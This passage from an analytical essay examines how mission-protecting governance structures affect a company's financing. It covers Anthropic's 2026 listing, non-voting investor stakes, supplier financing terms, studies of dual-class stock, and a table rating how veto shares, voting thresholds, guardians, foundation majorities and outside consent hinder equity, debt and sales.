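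The listing shows that a company with a guardian and a founder majority can raise more than $90 billion from the public, but not whether the same company would have raised the money more cheaply without them. If the structure lowered the share price by 10%, Anthropic would have issued about 142 million extra shares, counting the private sale that closed at the same time. Those shares would be worth $11.8 billion, or roughly 0.8% of the company. Nobody could have detected a discount of that size in the price.

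A governance discount of 10% could not be detected, because other uncertainties about Anthropic's value were far larger. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) notes that the $1.5 trillion valuation was below an earlier expectation of $2 trillion. That gap should not be attributed to governance, because OpenAI had also reduced the valuation it sought from private investors, to $1.25 trillion. Before the listing, PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimated that a gross margin below 35%, instead of the 44% it inferred, would cut Anthropic's fair value by 70% to 81%.

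Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* warned in June that public benefit status could lead some investors to discount the stock, particularly if the status returned to the news, as it arguably had during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. But Axios also thought Anthropic was one of the few companies that could go public in any market, and expected most institutions to spread their money across all the big AI companies. Investors who buy the whole sector have little reason to study one company's trust agreement, but a smaller developer could not count on attracting such investors.

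Buyers may also have expected the trust to do very little. Mowshowitz thought the filing tried to claim a large mission while sounding like a normal company, and that it played down Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety. If investors read it the same way, the $83 listing price assumed that the lock would not be used. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience while it burned billions of dollars. The first time the trust's directors hold back a profitable model, they will be asking for more patience, and the share price that week will be better evidence of the lock's cost than the listing price.

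### Money from Amazon and Google without votes

Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic, a stake worth roughly $420 billion at the listing price. Because their shares are non-voting, Anthropic could take their money without letting them elect directors or help override the guardians.

Like Amazon, Google agreed to limit its stake in Anthropic. It can own at most 15% and has no board seat, according to court documents that The New York Times described in March 2025. A cap is useful even when the shares carry no votes, because it limits how much the company depends on one investor and how many votes that investor's shares could later gain. An investor that supplies half of a company's capital can threaten to withhold the next payment, and Anthropic's non-voting shares gain votes when their owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

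The private sale alongside the listing is a rare test of what the missing votes were worth. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought $26.0 billion of non-voting stock with no discount, at the same $83 a share the public paid for voting stock.

The sale suggests that once a company has a controlling holder, it can issue non-voting stock at little or no extra cost. It doesn't show that votes are always worthless. A Class A vote is worth little while the founders hold 50.1%, so the seven companies gave up almost nothing by accepting shares without votes. Most of them also sell chips or computing power to Anthropic, so they profit from its growth as both suppliers and shareholders. Zinner reports that $12.5 billion of the money, from Google and AMD, replaced financing they had already agreed to provide.

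Suppliers that give up votes can seek protection in their contracts, which may hide some of a lock's cost. Rijo describes Broadcom's agreement to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent for chips. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a contractual "Breach Period", and the interest is added to the debt every quarter. A $1 billion note left unpaid for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion at 9% and $1.90 billion at 13%.

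Google's financing agreement matters more to a guardian, because Google can make some of the money conditional on revenue targets. Zinner puts the amount still available at $10 billion. If the trust's directors delayed a major model, Anthropic might miss a target and lose that financing just when its sales were weak. Outsiders can't tell how likely this is, because Anthropic blacked out the targets in the public copy.

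For now, the money from the listing makes the guardians harder to pressure, because Anthropic raised it well before needing it. The company expected to keep about $117 billion after fees, on top of the $131 billion it already had by Mowshowitz's count. The total is roughly three and a half times the $70.7 billion or so in contractual commitments due in the year after September 2026, before any new income or other spending. But Zinner puts total commitments at roughly $900 billion, so Anthropic will probably have to ask investors for money again.

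### What studies of other companies can tell a drafter

*The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Solomon, 2021) examined early-stage investment in Delaware PBCs during the first years after the state created the form and found that ordinary profit-seeking venture firms were among the investors. This is good evidence that public benefit status does not by itself deter venture capital.

It provides much less evidence about stronger locks. Status alone leaves investors free to choose the directors, and since 2020 a majority has been able to drop the status. A study of companies that got funding also misses founders who gave up a stricter clause during negotiations and companies that found no investors. Allbirds' complaint about financing flexibility is weak evidence on the other side, because a failing shoe company would have struggled to raise money under any legal form.

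There is more evidence about companies whose founders keep extra votes. In data compiled by Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Among all companies that listed that year, 41% did, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades, as Lichtenberg reports. Public investors now routinely buy shares with weaker voting rights.

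Ritter also found that technology companies with several share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years after listing, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. These returns don't show whether founder control reduced what companies raised, because they fit two opposite explanations. Founder-controlled companies may have performed better than buyers expected. Or buyers may have paid less for the shares at listing because of their weak votes, in which case later buyers gained what the company lost by selling cheaply.

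Selection is another problem, because founders can usually insist on extra votes only when investors badly want the shares. Companies with several share classes were therefore probably stronger to begin with. Anthropic is an extreme case, so its listing is weak evidence of what would happen if an ordinary start-up asked for the same terms.

Studies of company value come closer to measuring the discount. *Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) studied US companies with two share classes between 1995 and 2002. Companies were worth more when insiders owned a larger share of the profits, and less when insiders' share of the votes exceeded their share of the profits. If the same pattern holds for Anthropic, it should become less attractive to investors as its founders give away their stock and keep their votes. Its trust is an even more extreme case, since it owns none of the profits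 and elects most of the board.

The comparison is imperfect because investors usually fear that insiders will enrich themselves, and trustees with no shares have less opportunity to do that. But investors also have reason to worry about these trustees because they don't lose money when the company makes an expensive mistake, as a founder with a large stake would.

In his 2018 speech *Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, Robert Jackson, then a commissioner of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reported his office's comparison of companies whose extra votes lasted forever with companies whose extra votes expired. Their valuations were similar soon after listing, but seven or more years later, the companies with permanent extra votes traded at a significant discount. The later comparison is less certain because fewer companies had been listed for that long, but it suggests that investors worry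 more about control by an aging founder or the founder's heirs than about control by the founder they know.

An expiry date is therefore a minor concession on founder control but a major one on a mission lock, because a lock that ends in seven years may end just as the technology becomes most dangerous. Anthropic sensibly lets only the founders' share expire, but the expiry depends on founders leaving, so investors can't know when it will happen.

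### Which financing each closure hinders

The ratings below are judgements based on these cases and studies, not measurements. A foundation majority appears twice because a duty to keep most of the *votes* costs far less than a duty to keep most of the *shares*.

| Closure | New equity | Acquisitions paid for in stock | Debt | Listing | Sale of the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto share | Some at a start-up, little at a giant | Little | High if lenders want the models as security | Little | High |
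| Higher voting threshold | High if it covers all new share classes | Some | Little | Some | Some |
| Guardians without an override | High | Some | Little | Some | High |
| Foundation majority of votes | Little | Little | Little | Little | High |
| Foundation majority of shares | High | High | Little | Some | High |
| Outside consent | Some | Little | Little | Some | High |

A **veto share** mainly reduces investors' chance of a profitable takeover. Suppose Tern's investors see a 30% chance that somebody will offer 40% more than Tern's standalone value, and expect the panel to refuse half of such offers. They would value Tern at 1.12 times its standalone value without the veto and 1.06 times with it. The discount is about 5%, so Tern would give up an extra $11 million of stock to raise $200 million. At Anthropic the same veto would cost almost nothing, because hardly anyone could buy a company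 worth $1.5 trillion. Adding the veto early makes sense if the founders can afford the discount, because investors may later be unwilling to give up a right they already have.

The veto can make borrowing harder if it covers pledging the company's model weights as collateral, because a lender that can't seize an asset will charge more or refuse to lend. Lenders to an AI company can often take its computers as collateral instead. A drafter can therefore exempt computers from the veto but still cover the model weights, which protects the mission with little effect on borrowing.

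**Higher threshold.** A clause that requires 75% of the votes for any new class of shares makes emergency fundraising risky. If a rescue investor insists on a new senior class, a holder of just over 25% of the votes can demand payment for its consent. Juniper's directors used a merger to avoid such bargaining, but a well-drafted lock would have blocked that merger. The company can authorize a large amount of non-voting preferred stock in advance and apply the 75% rule only to shares that carry votes or could gain them. It can then raise money in a crisis without asking the holders whose votes protect its purpose to relax the clause.

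A listing usually requires a new charter, so the threshold also gives a minority some bargaining power then. That power is less dangerous during a listing because nearly every shareholder gains from being able to sell.

**Guardians without an override.** A small yearly risk can produce a large discount, because much of a fast-growing company's value lies far in the future. Suppose investors want a 10% annual return and expect payouts to grow by 5% a year. The shares are worth 1/(0.10 − 0.05) = 20 times next year's payout. If investors also see a 2% chance each year that the guardians will destroy half the company's value, they expect to lose 1% a year and need an 11% return to make up for it. The shares are then worth 1/(0.11 − 0.05), or about 17 times the payout, a discount of 17%.

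An override that halved the risk would reduce the discount to about 9%. Anthropic raised $117.6 billion before fees from its listing and private sale, so the difference would be worth about $9 billion in stock. The 2% is invented, and three companies are too few to estimate the real figure. But Fried and Reiter's case for an override follows the same logic.

A buyer of the whole company faces the same danger. Fried and Reiter point out that Unilever lost far more market value during its fight with Ben & Jerry's board than the ice cream company was worth, although the fight was only one cause of the loss. A buyer who expects a similar loss could rationally offer very little for a company whose guardians the buyer can't remove.

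**Foundation majority.** Requiring a foundation to own at least 51% of the shares caps how much new equity the company can sell to other investors. If the foundation owns 60% of a company worth $100 billion, the company can raise $17.6 billion before the foundation's stake falls to 51%. After that, the company must borrow, or the foundation must buy enough of the new shares to stay at 51%. Paying for acquisitions in stock also dilutes the foundation, which leaves less room to raise money. Carlsberg's foundation dropped its requirement to own at least 51% of the capital partly for this reason, but kept its majority of the votes.

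A majority from a special class of shares, like the OpenAI Foundation's, avoids the limit. The Foundation's exception for some shares issued in acquisitions lets the company buy a small start-up with shares without a separate negotiation. The exception needs a cap, since a company could otherwise issue enough voting shares through acquisitions to weaken the lock.

**Outside consent.** Requiring outside consent mainly makes fundraising slower and less certain. The attorneys general took more than a year to review OpenAI's restructuring, which closed only two months before SoftBank's deadline. A slightly longer review could have cost OpenAI $20 billion, even if the states had eventually approved everything. A drafter can limit this risk by requiring outside consent only when the guardian gives up power, so that ordinary share sales and loans don't need it. Investors also have less reason to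 make their funding conditional on relaxing the lock if they know in advance that no one will relax it.

Guardians can also slow a company down, even if they never refuse anything. Fried told Gioino that managers and investors now also need agreement from the trust or its directors, which "can throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business. The delay does the most harm in a financing crisis or a competitive acquisition, when the other side may leave. For routine deals, a company can reduce the delay by giving the guardian a fixed period to answer and treating silence as consent, but for a sale or a transfer of its best models, silence should count as refusal.

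Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati avoided all these costs by starting AI companies without guardians after leaving OpenAI. Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will deliberately choose guardians whom investors can't remove. Fried thinks others might copy Anthropic if its structure works for 10 or 15 years.

Sutskever's and Murati's choices don't prove that investors would have refused a guardian. Both had seen a board dismiss a chief executive and nearly lose the company, and may not have wanted a board that could do the same to them. A founder can raise money on the promise of personal control, as many technology founders do. A guardian requires investors to accept that control and the founder to give some of it up.
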